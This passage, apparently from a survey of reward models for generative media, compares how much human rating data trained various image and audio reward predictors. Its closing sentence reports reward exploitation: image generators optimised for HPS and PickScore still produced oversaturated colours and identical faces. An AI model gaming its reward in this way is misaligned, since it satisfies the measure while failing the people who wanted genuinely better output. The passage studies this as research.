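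**Image rewards draw on more human judgments.** The aesthetics predictor that Black and colleagues used was trained on 176,000 ratings, and PickScore on a large collection of comparisons between images for the same prompt. Human-CLAP was trained on 1,925 rated pairs, and BATON used 2,763 annotated clips. Some audio projects had much more data. The Audiobox predictors used ratings of about 97,000 clips, and MusicRL collected 300,000 comparisons. The gap is widest in judging whether a sound effect matches its prompt. More judgments may make a reward harder to exploit, but image generators optimised for HPS still produced oversaturated colours, and those optimised for PickScore still produced identical faces.
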